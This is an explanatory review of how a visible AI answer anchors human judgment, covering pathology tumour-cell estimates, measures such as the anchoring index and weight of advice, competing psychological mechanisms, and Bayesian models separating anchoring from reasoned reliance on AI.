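# Anchoring on AI Recommendations: How a Visible AI Answer Shifts Human Judgment and Why People Do Not Notice

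## What anchoring is and how it is measured when the anchor comes from an AI

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgment to shift toward a number or answer they saw first. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers unrelated to the question. It now matters in practice wherever software shows its answer before the person deciding has formed a view.

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. They usually do this by eye, because counting takes too long, and they disagree with one another a good deal. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so a pathologist who wrongly puts a sample above that line may lead colleagues to trust a negative test result that means little. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made such estimates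 with an AI system's figure on the screen. Suppose the figure is 70 percent, and a pathologist looks at the tissue and settles on 55. If the same pathologist would have said 40 without seeing the figure, it has moved the judgment by 15 points.

The 70 in this case is the anchor. The 40 is the unaided judgment, which is what the same person would have said without seeing the AI's answer, and nobody recorded it. An anchoring effect is a measured difference between the judgments of people who saw different anchors, or between those of people who saw an anchor and people who saw none. "Anchoring" also commonly refers to one theory of what causes the effect, that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, Chapman and Johnson (2000) recommend distinguishing the experimental procedure, the result and the psychological process, since different processes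 can produce similar results.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 that looked random but was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, as Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

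In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set out a way to put such results on a common scale. Their anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two anchors. For the wheel of fortune:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the two groups answered alike, and an index of 1 means their answers were as far apart as the anchors.

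Jacowitz and Kahneman also had a calibration group estimate the same quantities with no anchor, and they placed their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. This makes anchors comparably extreme across questions, so researchers can pool the results. The unanchored estimates also provide a baseline for measuring each anchor's effect. If an unanchored group had put the African share of the United Nations at 30 percent, the low anchor would have moved estimates 5 of a possible 20 points and the high anchor 15 of a possible 35, a proportionally larger effect. With an AI tool, people who do the same task without the tool serve as the calibration group.

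The index describes a group, so it doesn't show how far each person moved. A value of 0.36 could mean that everyone moved about a third of the way toward the anchor, or that about a third of the people adopted the anchor and the rest ignored it. Those would be quite different problems for a hospital choosing how to use an AI tool.

### Weight of advice

Research on how people take advice offers a measure for single judgments. In its standard set-up, the judge-advisor system, a person gives a numerical estimate, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual formula:

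weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the pathologist first says 40, then sees the AI's 70 and settles on 55, the weight is 15 / 30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the pathologist adopted it in full.

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when the advisor sounded good. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) reports the overall average as 39 percent. Researchers usually consider this too little, because two well-meant, independent estimates tend to be most useful when averaged, which would mean moving 50 percent of the way. That benchmark suits two people of similar skill,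 but not an AI system that is far better or far worse than its user, so a large shift toward an AI's answer is not proof of error.

The formula gives no weight when the AI's advice equals the person's first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, the weight can be extreme. For example, a pathologist who goes from 68 to 74 after seeing 70 gets a weight of 3. These cases are usually few. In the first experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, 0.67 percent of the weights were undefined and another 2.67 percent were below 0 or above 1. Researchers commonly change weights outside this range to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues warn that this can pull the average toward the middle and hide the true size of the effect.

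They used a bounded version instead, which divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining to the AI's figure. It always falls between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the movement. Suppose the pathologist distrusts the AI's 70 and lowers an estimate of 40 to 25. The ordinary formula gives −0.5, but the bounded one gives 15 / (15 + 45), or 0.25, which looks like mild acceptance. Random variation between two estimates also looks like acceptance, because every movement counts as positive and so can't cancel out.

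Regression avoids some of this. It treats the final estimate as a mixture of the first estimate and the advice, and finds the weights that best fit the data. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) develop a version of the method for advice research and point out that it also suits anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that regression works less well when judge and advisor draw on the same information. A pathologist and an AI system look at the same tissue, so their figures tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the final estimate.

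### When the AI's answer comes first

Calculating any of these versions of the weight requires a first estimate. In a human-first workflow, the person records one before seeing the AI's answer and may then revise it. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's answer from the start, so there is no first estimate to record. The pathologist's record then contains only the AI's 70 and the pathologist's final 55. If the unaided judgment would have been 40, the weight was 0.5. If it would have been 50, the weight was 0.25, and if it would have been 55 anyway, the AI had no influence. Asking the pathologist afterwards does not help much, because the pathologist has already seen the anchor.

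A weight from a human-first study also can't substitute for the missing AI-first weight. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring among the proposed reasons why people discount advice, because they stay too close to their own first estimate. On that account, the anchor is the person's own number in a human-first workflow and the AI's number in an AI-first one. The average weight of 0.39 may well understate how far people move toward the AI's answer when they see it first, but confirming this would require a direct comparison of the two workflows.

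Researchers can work around this gap in several ways. The cleanest is to randomly assign some people to see the AI's answer and others to see none, then compare the groups' average judgments. Researchers can also show people different AI answers for the same case, such as 30 for some and 70 for others. This follows the same logic as the wheel experiment and allows them to calculate an anchoring index. Both designs can establish that the AI's answer caused a shift, but neither can show what a particular pathologist would have said without it.

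To get a baseline for each judgment, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had their experts estimate the same images without the AI two weeks earlier. This avoided making the experts commit to a number moments before seeing the AI's. But someone who judges the same slide twice will often give two different numbers with no AI involved. If the second look and the AI's figure both tend to be accurate, the second estimate may also move toward the AI's figure even when the person never sees it. A group that judged without the AI both times would show how large this shift is. All 28 experts had the AI in the second round, so the experiment could not separate this shift from the AI's influence.

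Another design, which matters most for anchors that carry real information, gives people the same information in a different order. Chapman and Johnson observe that experiments with informative anchors often use this approach. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. (The correct answer is 40,320.) Both groups had identical information, so the difference must come from what they saw first. The same reasoning applies to comparing AI-first with human-first use of AI tools. That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of order, because human-first also makes people commit to a view, which may have its own effect.

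### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias often appears in the same studies as anchoring. It means accepting a machine's output in place of checking, whatever the psychological cause. If an AI estimates 70, a pathologist who enters 70 without looking at the slide shows automation bias, while one who studies the slide carefully and answers 55, instead of the 40 they would have given alone, shows anchoring. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. In those cases, the system may have given no answer to anchor on.

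In confirmation bias, people seek out and favour evidence that supports a view they already hold, and discount other evidence. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this overweighting of a prior belief from anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the AI's output.

Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues treat anchoring as one aspect of automation bias. Their team has published work on tumour-cell estimates under three labels, with the same task, the same design and 28 experts each time. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted the correct judgments that experts abandoned for wrong AI advice. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation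 bias by checking whether experts followed the AI more closely when its figure resembled their own mistaken one. The 2026 analysis measured how far estimates moved toward the AI's figure and called that anchoring.

The labels cover different subsets of the data, but they don't necessarily describe different mental processes. In the automation-bias count, an estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the 25 percent line as the true value. If a sample is truly below the line and an AI figure of 40 moves an expert's estimate from 20 to 30, the shift is counted because the estimate becomes incorrect. An AI figure can also move an estimate from 40 to 50 for a sample well above the line, but that shift isn't counted because both estimates are correct.

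Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, find a similar problem in research on doctors who hear a suggested diagnosis. A doctor who ends up agreeing may have given the suggestion too much weight at the outset, or may have adopted it as a hypothesis and then looked for support. Without a record of what the doctor suspected beforehand, the final diagnosis is consistent with both explanations. Martínez and Martínez propose varying whether doctors state their hypotheses before or after the cue, and whether the cue is a meaningful suggestion or an irrelevant detail such as the patient's place in the queue. An AI's diagnosis is a meaningful suggestion, so studies that show it to doctors before they make their own diagnosis have the same ambiguity.

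### How an AI's answer differs from a random number

Chapman and Johnson have good reason to concentrate on uninformative anchors. If people agree that a number is irrelevant and it still shifts their judgment, the shift is a bias. A shift toward an AI's answer is not necessarily a bias, because the answer concerns the case at hand and is often right. In the pathology experiment, the AI's cell detections were highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. An AI's answer can also come with reasons. The experts' screen marked the cells the system had detected and showed example images to explain its figure. A pathologist who disregarded all this would be discarding evidence. Moving from 40 to 55 might therefore be reasoned reliance, which means giving the AI's answer the weight justified by what is known about its reliability and the pathologist's own.

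Collins applies this point to the experiments of Rastogi and colleagues. The researchers told participants that an AI was 85 percent accurate and gave them training examples consistent with that figure. In the first experiment's test, they then reversed some of the AI's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58 percent. Participants who followed the wrong answers did worse, but they were acting sensibly on what they had learned. Collins thinks people more often make the opposite mistake of departing too far from an algorithm that performs better than they do.

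The objection is strong against any study that treats agreement with a wrong AI as sufficient proof of bias, but it does not show that sensible use explains the whole shift. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. Across four experiments, people gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still moved their judgments. Whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a computer made no difference. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told people that the advice was useless, and people still moved toward it. This anchoring part of the movement did not depend on how good the advice was. If AI tools work the same way, some of the pathologist's 15 points could be justified and some not, within a single judgment.

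Studies of AI anchors therefore have to test whether the shift occurs, whether it is more than sensible use of the AI's answer, and whether people can notice it. Random assignment can show that the shift occurs. Judging whether it is more than sensible use requires a standard for how far people should have moved, such as the one from Bayesian probability theory. To test whether people can notice the shift, researchers have to compare what people report about their own judgments with a shift measured in some other way, because the pathologist who answered 55 never saw the 40 to compare it with.

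## Laboratory experiments on how an anchor changes a judgment

A pathologist who would have said 40 percent might say 55 after seeing an AI's estimate of 70. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this shift and still disagree about them. The disagreement matters to anyone designing an AI tool. If the pathologist started at 70 and stopped adjusting too soon, extra effort might help. If the 70 drew the pathologist's attention to the tumour cells and away from the other cells, extra effort might only mean a longer look at the tumour cells.

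Chapman and Johnson describe three stages at which an anchor could act. A person gathers information from memory or the surroundings, combines it into an overall impression, and expresses that impression on a scale such as percent or dollars. A remedy aimed at a late stage probably won't work if the anchor has already affected what information the person gathered.

### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people start from the anchor, move away from it and usually stop too soon. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this process as a loop. The person asks whether the anchor could be the answer and, if not, shifts it in the direction that seems right and asks again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who is unsure finds a range of values plausible, so they stop near the edge of the range closest to the anchor.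 For example, a pathologist who thinks anything from 30 to 60 percent is possible would stop near 60 if the anchor were 70 percent and near 30 if it were 10 percent.

The width of the range therefore affects the size of the anchoring effect. Lee and Morewedge (2021) separate this width from a person's tendency to stop early within the range. Suppose the pathologist always goes a quarter of the way into the range. With a range of 30 to 60, a high anchor leads to 52.5 and a low one to 37.5, a gap of 15 points. With a range of 25 to 65, the answers are 55 and 35, a gap of 20. In general:

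gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers = width of range × (1 − 2f)

Here f is the fraction of the range that the person crosses before stopping. An uncertain person can therefore show a larger anchoring effect than a confident one without being worse at adjusting.

The best support for insufficient adjustment comes from anchors that people think of themselves. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, and go down because they know that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature. Epley and Gilovich (2004), in *Are adjustments insufficient?*, found that people adjust from such self-generated anchors, which they know to be wrong but close, and that they tend to adjust too little. People did not adjust from uncertain anchors that came from someone else. For some years, researchers used insufficient adjustment to explain the effects of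 self-generated anchors and looked for other explanations when the experimenter provided the number.

An AI's answer is a provided anchor and usually a plausible one, and the adjustment account has the most trouble explaining the effect of plausible anchors. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point out that a person who finds the anchor acceptable has no reason to adjust away from it. They cite an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale asked people to value a house with an actual listing price of $74,900. The participants saw listing prices between $65,900 and $83,900, all of them believable, and their valuations still followed the price they had seen.

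The adjustment account also has trouble explaining a finding by Jacowitz and Kahneman. About 15 percent of their calibration group, who saw no anchor, gave estimates below the low anchor. When new participants only had to say whether the quantity was higher or lower than that anchor, a much larger share said lower. Chapman and Johnson conclude that the anchor had changed people's view of the quantity before they had any estimate to adjust.

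If adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, people who are busy with something else should stop sooner and show more anchoring. Epley and Gilovich reported such results, including in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006). Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated the tests in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (2024) and again found robust anchoring, but the effect was no larger when people had to keep other material in mind and no smaller among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

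### The evidence against one-directional adjustment

*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the account. It expresses the loop as a formula in which the distance from the anchor equals the number of steps completed before the person stops, times the size of each step. A pathologist who starts at 70 and moves down 5 points a second reaches 55 after three seconds, but answers 65 if interrupted after one second. Under this formula, time pressure should keep people closer to the anchor.

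The team ran four preregistered experiments with 898 participants, all with provided anchors. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a given number. A time limit cut the median duration of the task from 266 seconds to 124. The gap between estimates made after high and low anchors was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, and the difference between these two gaps was well within chance. In another experiment, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, and the others took 9.9. The anchoring effect was large in both groups, and time pressure did not reliably increase it.

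The other two experiments changed how people answered, and neither showed the usual anchoring effect. In one, 290 people marked the distance between two cities on a line from 0 to 1,300 km, and raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. In the other, 60 people looked at a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between two possible counts of the letter b. The anchor had no detectable effect on their choices, but the team had planned for 100 participants, and the smaller sample could have missed a modest effect. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

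The set-up may partly explain the reversal on the line. The hints told people which side of the anchor the answer was on, and the line had fixed ends. Someone who knew only that a distance was more than 400 km might click halfway between 400 and 1,300, at 850, while someone who knew only that it was less than 800 km might click halfway between 0 and 800, at 400. The lower anchor would then produce the higher answer, even if neither person had adjusted from an anchor.

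The results on time pressure are harder to dismiss, because four different tasks gave no sign that people move steadily away from a provided anchor and get further when they have more time. However, people in a hurry may take the same steps faster, and in the city experiment everyone had to answer in the last two seconds of the allotted time, so the pressure at that moment was the same for all. The experiments also did not test self-generated anchors. Röseler and colleagues want to keep the idea of adjustment but drop the assumption that it goes in one direction. If people move away from the anchor and then partly back, extra time adds steps but does not take them further from it. That would fit the data, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because time pressure no longer has a predictable effect.

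### Selective accessibility and confirmatory search

According to the selective accessibility account, an anchor changes which evidence a person thinks of. Someone asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65 percent of the United Nations first considers whether the figure could be 65 percent. They look for facts that fit, such as Africa being a huge continent with more countries than they can name. When they make their own estimate, these facts come to mind most easily, so the estimate comes out high. The facts may all be true, but the person goes wrong because they don't think of the facts that point to a lower figure.

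Strack and Mussweiler tested this account in three experiments. In the first, 32 students said whether one dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral, such as its height, was larger or smaller than an anchor. They then estimated either that dimension or a different one. For the Gate, the anchors were 25 and 150 metres. The high and low anchors produced average estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when both questions concerned the same dimension, but 0.24 apart when the dimension changed. Both groups saw the same numbers in the same units, so the number alone could not explain the difference. The result fits the account, because facts suggesting that the Gate is tall do not help much in estimating its width.

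The second experiment varied which object the students estimated. They compared the Antarctic winter temperature with −20°C or −50°C and then estimated the temperature of either the Antarctic or Hawaii. They also answered a similar pair of questions about the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. Estimates moved toward the anchor when the object was the same and away from it when the object was different. An Antarctic that seems mild can serve as a standard of comparison that makes Hawaii seem less warm. Each condition in these two experiments had only eight people, so the effect sizes are imprecise.

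The third experiment, with 67 people, measured response times. Some anchors were plausible, such as 64 or 79 for Gandhi's age, and others were absurd, such as 9 or 140. People typically took about 7.2 seconds to compare the quantity with a plausible anchor and 6.5 seconds with an absurd one (converted from the logarithms in the paper). Their own estimates then took about 4.4 seconds after a plausible anchor and 6.6 seconds after an absurd one. Strack and Mussweiler argue that people can reject an age of 140 without recalling anything about Gandhi, so they have to recall facts about him when they make their estimate. But people may also have treated a plausible anchor as a ready-made answer, which would make the estimate quick even without recalling facts.

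Researchers have also tried to measure more directly which knowledge an anchor brings to mind. In a study described in *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, 2004), participants said whether the average German car cost more or less than either 20,000 or 40,000 marks. They then decided as quickly as possible whether strings of letters were words. They were faster to recognise names such as Mercedes and BMW after the high anchor, and names such as VW after the low one.

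This kind of evidence has since weakened. Harris and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with an established test of selective accessibility and a fifth with another method. None produced evidence for the mechanism, although they describe anchoring as remarkably robust. An online register of replications lists their work as a failed replication of *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, the paper by Mussweiler and Strack that contains the car experiment. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (Štěpán Bahník, 2021) used a simpler test, asking people to name an example from the category in question after the comparison. If a high anchor brings expensive cars to mind, people should name expensive cars, but the study found no such effect.

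Röseler and colleagues treat selective accessibility as falsified, which may go too far. Harris and colleagues argue that some of the tests had a shaky theoretical basis and advise against using them. If they are right, the early successes and the failures on those tests are both weaker evidence than they seemed. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) offers some evidence for selective accessibility. Bahník and Strack reasoned that an anchor should have no influence if the estimation question alone would bring the same facts to mind, and they reported that such overlap weakened anchoring.

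The failed tests mostly concern what an anchor activates in memory, whereas Chapman and Johnson's evidence concerns what people look at and think about. They had people evaluate apartments described on screen by three attributes. People spent more time on an apartment's good features after seeing a high anchor, and more on its bad features after a low one. Other experiments asked for predictions, such as the chance that a Republican would win the presidency. Asking people for a reason against the anchor reduced its influence, but asking for a reason in its favour made no difference, presumably because they were already thinking of such reasons.

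That is a form of confirmatory search, and it doesn't require any automatic memory process. It is also the part of the theory most relevant to AI tools, because the user often has the evidence on the screen and must decide where to look.

### Accounts that need no comparison

Some researchers have proposed that merely seeing a number can shift an estimate, even if the person doesn't compare it with anything. In this account, called numeric priming, a recently seen number stays in memory and comes to mind as a possible answer when the person needs an estimate. Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that even copying out pages of numbers could shift a later, unrelated estimate.

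A result from Kahneman and Knetsch fits this account. They asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up certain lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. Some residents in each group then estimated how much the average resident would contribute. Their mean estimates were $14 after the $25 question and $36 after the $200 question. Others estimated the percentage of residents who would pay $100, and their answers, 24 and 29 percent, did not differ reliably. If the anchor had worked by changing thoughts about how much people care for the lakes, it should have affected both kinds of estimate. A dollar figure in memory could affect only the first, because it is a possible answer only to the question about dollars.

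The Brandenburg Gate experiment is the strongest evidence against numeric priming, because an anchor in metres barely affected an estimate in metres once the dimension changed. Mussweiler and colleagues add that an anchor can still have an influence a week later. If numeric priming were the cause, any of the hundreds of other numbers people meet in a week should have displaced it. *Subliminal anchoring* (Mussweiler and Englich, 2005) reported an extreme version of the idea, that numbers could shift estimates even if people saw them too briefly to notice. Two close, preregistered replications in 2021 with very high statistical power found no anchoring.

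Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts the response scale. After someone has thought about 5 kilograms, 100 kilograms seems like a lot. If they then estimate the weight of a large animal, they choose a lower number than they otherwise would, although their impression of the animal has not changed. In their account, the anchor affects only how people translate an impression into a number, so it should have no influence when the answer is on a different scale. Frederick and Mochon found no anchoring across different scales, and the lake experiment also fits their account.

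The distortion should be brief, however, because any new number on the same scale would replace it. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, used this prediction to test the theory. Participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale, and only then estimated the objects' values. They had considered a dozen other numbers before estimating the first object, so any distortion from its own anchor should have disappeared. The estimate still shifted toward that anchor. Scale distortion may contribute when an estimate immediately follows the anchor, but it can't explain this result.

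None of these explanations has fully held up, although anchoring itself is among the more dependable effects in psychology. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that a large multi-laboratory project reproduced the classic results, while studies of what people would pay for things have had inconsistent results. Several mechanisms may contribute to anchoring, in proportions that vary by task.

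### Sentences that followed the dice

Most of these experiments asked students about things they had no reason to care about. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether random numbers would also influence legal professionals. According to *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years of experience read a realistic file about a woman who had shoplifted from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence.

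The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* reports an average sentence of about six months from those who saw the higher demand and about four months from those who saw the lower one. The demands were six months apart, so the anchoring index is about 0.33, close to the value for the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

Some participants might not have believed that the demand was random, so in a further experiment junior lawyers determined it themselves by rolling dice and wrote the result on their questionnaire. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Of the lawyers, 79 percent said the number was irrelevant to their decision. The lawyers still gave longer sentences after a nine than after a three. The researchers also reported that a high demand made incriminating arguments come to mind more readily, which would fit selective accessibility.

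The dice experiment is one of the best-known experiments on anchoring, but no direct replication with legal professionals appears to have been published in the twenty years since. Other work by the same researchers has held up poorly, including the subliminal experiments and the tests of what anchors bring to mind, so their explanation of the sentencing result is more doubtful than the result itself. Anchoring on random numbers replicates well with ordinary participants, and lawyers are probably susceptible too. The size of the effect is much less certain, as is its relevance to a real trial, where a judge hears the evidence at length and faces a defendant.

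Professional experience did not protect the participants. Englich reports that in related studies, experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their decisions. Knowing the specific quantity does seem to help. *What have I just done?* describes a study of price estimates in Germany around the introduction of the euro. Before the change, anchors had more influence on estimates in euros than in marks. Several months after it, when people were used to the euro, anchors had more influence on estimates in marks. Judges can gain little knowledge of this kind about sentencing, because even the most experienced judge has no correct answer to remember. Many tasks that people give to AI tools also lack a correct answer that people could remember.

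### What follows for an AI's answer

These experiments used trivia questions, prices and court files, so applying their mechanisms to AI is mostly extrapolation. Besides the mechanisms above, people may move toward a number because they assume nobody would mention it if it were far from the truth. Mussweiler and colleagues call this conversational inference. The assumption is often correct for an AI's answer, and acting on it is part of reasoned reliance. The other mechanisms matter when people move further than reasoned reliance justifies.

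If anchoring works through insufficient adjustment, an AI would influence people most when its error is believable. Suppose a pathologist considers anything from 30 to 60 percent possible. If the AI gives 90, the pathologist rejects the figure and comes down to about 60. If it gives 58, the pathologist accepts it without considering 35 or 45, which are also in the range. More time would not help someone who has already stopped adjusting. This fits the results of Röseler and colleagues, which did not change under time pressure. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before a final answer might help, because the person then has to consider the end of the range farther from the AI's figure.

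Confirmatory search would affect where the pathologist looks. After seeing the AI's figure of 70, they might examine the areas dense with tumour cells and pass quickly over the connective tissue and immune cells that would support a figure of 40. A more conscientious pathologist could spend longer on the slide and collect more evidence for 70. Similarly, Chapman and Johnson found that people who first listed things they did that affected their health then showed more anchoring when they estimated deaths from disease, perhaps because they had more material to select from. Effort would help if the pathologist spent it on a different question, such as whether the slide looks the way it would if the AI's figure were too high.

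Many AI answers also come with supporting arguments, which laboratory anchors almost never do. These arguments could strengthen anchoring by supplying one-sided evidence that people would otherwise have to find themselves. But an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack suggests they could also weaken it. Participants who were given a list of thoughts that another participant had produced in response to an anchor showed less anchoring than a control group, while those who wrote down their own thoughts showed the usual amount. Mussweiler and Strack suspect that people distrust someone else's reasons and look for counterarguments, but accept their own without question. An AI's explanation could therefore make users more critical if they treat its reasons like a stranger's, but not if they come to regard those reasons as their own. Which happens probably depends on how much they trust the system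 and how fluent its arguments are.

If the number itself causes the anchoring, its meaning matters less. A display might show an estimate of 40 percent tumour cells next to a confidence score of 95 percent. Under numeric priming, the 95 could pull the pathologist's estimate upward. Under selective accessibility, the 95 should have little effect, because confidence in an estimate is not evidence of more tumour cells. Scale distortion would change the percentage the pathologist writes down but not their impression of the slide, so they should still rank several slides correctly by tumour content. Studying the tissue carefully would then not remove the effect, but answering on a different scale might.

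Much of what people now get from AI systems is in words, such as a diagnosis, a legal argument or a draft report. These outputs have no response scale to distort and leave no figure in memory. Adjustment is also hard to define, since there is no obvious distance between pneumonia and heart failure. The tendency to stop at the first acceptable answer still applies. A doctor who finds the AI's diagnosis plausible may never list the alternatives they would have started with alone. Confirmatory search also applies unchanged, because the doctor can look for signs of pneumonia just as a pathologist looks for tumour cells. Of the proposed mechanisms, confirmatory search gives the clearest predictions for AI advice in words.

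Researchers could test these predictions by recording what people examine as well as what they answer. For example, they could show two groups of pathologists the same slide, one with an AI figure of 70 and the other with a figure of 30. If the group shown 70 spends more time on tumour-rich areas, the pathologists are searching selectively. If both groups look at the same areas for the same time and still give different answers, the AI's figure must influence them at a later stage, when they combine the evidence or turn their impression into a number.

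## Formal models that separate anchoring from reasoned reliance

A pathologist who would have estimated 40 percent alone, but says 55 after seeing the AI's estimate of 70, has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate. Whether that is too far depends on how accurate the pathologist and the AI are. Researchers can use formal models to calculate how far a rational person would move, and compare that with how far people actually move. The models also show that someone with a mistaken but reasonable belief about an AI's accuracy can behave exactly like someone who is anchored to its answer, which makes the comparison difficult.

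### The rational weight for an estimate

Suppose the pathologist's estimates are correct on average but have a typical error of 10 points (a standard deviation, in technical terms), and the same is true of the AI's. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination weights each figure by the inverse of its error variance, which is the typical error squared:

weight on the AI's figure = own error² / (own error² + AI error²)

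If the pathologist and the AI both have a typical error of 10, the weight on the AI's answer is 0.5 and the pathologist should say 55. If the AI's typical error is 20, the weight falls to 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2, and the pathologist should say 46. An answer of 55 is therefore reasoned reliance when the AI's typical error is 10, but nine points too high when it is 20.

The assumption of unrelated errors is often wrong, since a badly stained slide can mislead both the pathologist and the AI. If r is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes:

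weight = (own error² − r × own error × AI error) / (own error² + AI error² − 2r × own error × AI error)

When the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate, the weight on the AI's answer stays at 0.5. But if the AI's typical error is 20 and the correlation is 0.5, the weight is zero, and the pathologist should ignore the AI and stay at 40. A researcher who overlooked the correlation would expect an answer of 46 and wrongly conclude that the pathologist had underused the AI.

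### Counting the AI's figure twice

These calculations start from the unaided judgment of 40, which the pathologist never forms in an AI-first workflow. Suppose seeing the AI's 70 has already raised their reading of the slide to 50, perhaps because they looked harder for tumour cells. They mistake the 50 for their independent view and, knowing that the AI is about as accurate as they are, average the two figures to get 60. Measured from the unaided 40, they have moved 20 of a possible 30 points, so the effective weight on the AI's estimate is two thirds instead of one half.

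More generally, suppose the anchor pulls a person's own reading a share p of the way to the AI's figure, and the person then deliberately gives the AI a weight of w:

effective weight = p + (1 − p) × w

In the example, anchoring produces p (one third), and reasoning about the AI's reliability produces w (one half). The pathologist applied the right rule to a reading that the AI had already influenced, so rechecking their reasoning would not reveal the mistake.

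The harm depends on the quality of the AI. If the pathologist and the AI make independent errors of 10 points each, a proper average has a typical error of 7.1 points, and double-counting the AI raises this only slightly, to 7.5. If the AI's typical error is 20 points, the pathologist correctly gives it a weight of only 0.2, but starts from a reading the AI has already pulled to 50, and so answers 54 instead of 46. When the AI pulls every reading a third of the way towards its own answer, the pathologist's typical error is 10.7 points, compared with 8.9 at the right weight and 10 with no AI. A poor AI tool can therefore make its user less accurate than working alone, even if the user knows exactly how poor it is.

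People can also count evidence twice without any anchoring. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person with "correlation neglect", who treats agreement with the AI as independent confirmation even though both relied on some of the same evidence. For example, a doctor might have five equally strong clues, three for pneumonia and two for heart failure. An AI given only the two clues for heart failure recommends that diagnosis. The recommendation adds no new evidence, but a doctor who counts the AI's two clues as new now has four for heart failure against three for pneumonia, and switches to heart failure.

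*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the overlap is large and a person ignores it, a more capable AI can lower that person's accuracy by supplying more evidence to count twice. The doctor's switch looks like anchoring from the outside, but the doctor needs to know which clues the AI used, while hiding the AI's answer until the pathologist has recorded an estimate would address the pathologist's problem.

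### Anchoring in yes-or-no decisions

Many AI tools give a category instead of a number. For these cases, Rastogi and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of an answer by the strength of each piece of evidence for it. They raise each factor to a power to represent bias:

odds for the AI's answer = (own evidence)^alpha × (AI's evidence)^beta × (prior odds)^gamma

For a rational person, all three powers equal 1. A beta above 1 means the person gives the AI's answer too much weight, which is how Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring. A gamma above 1 represents confirmation bias.

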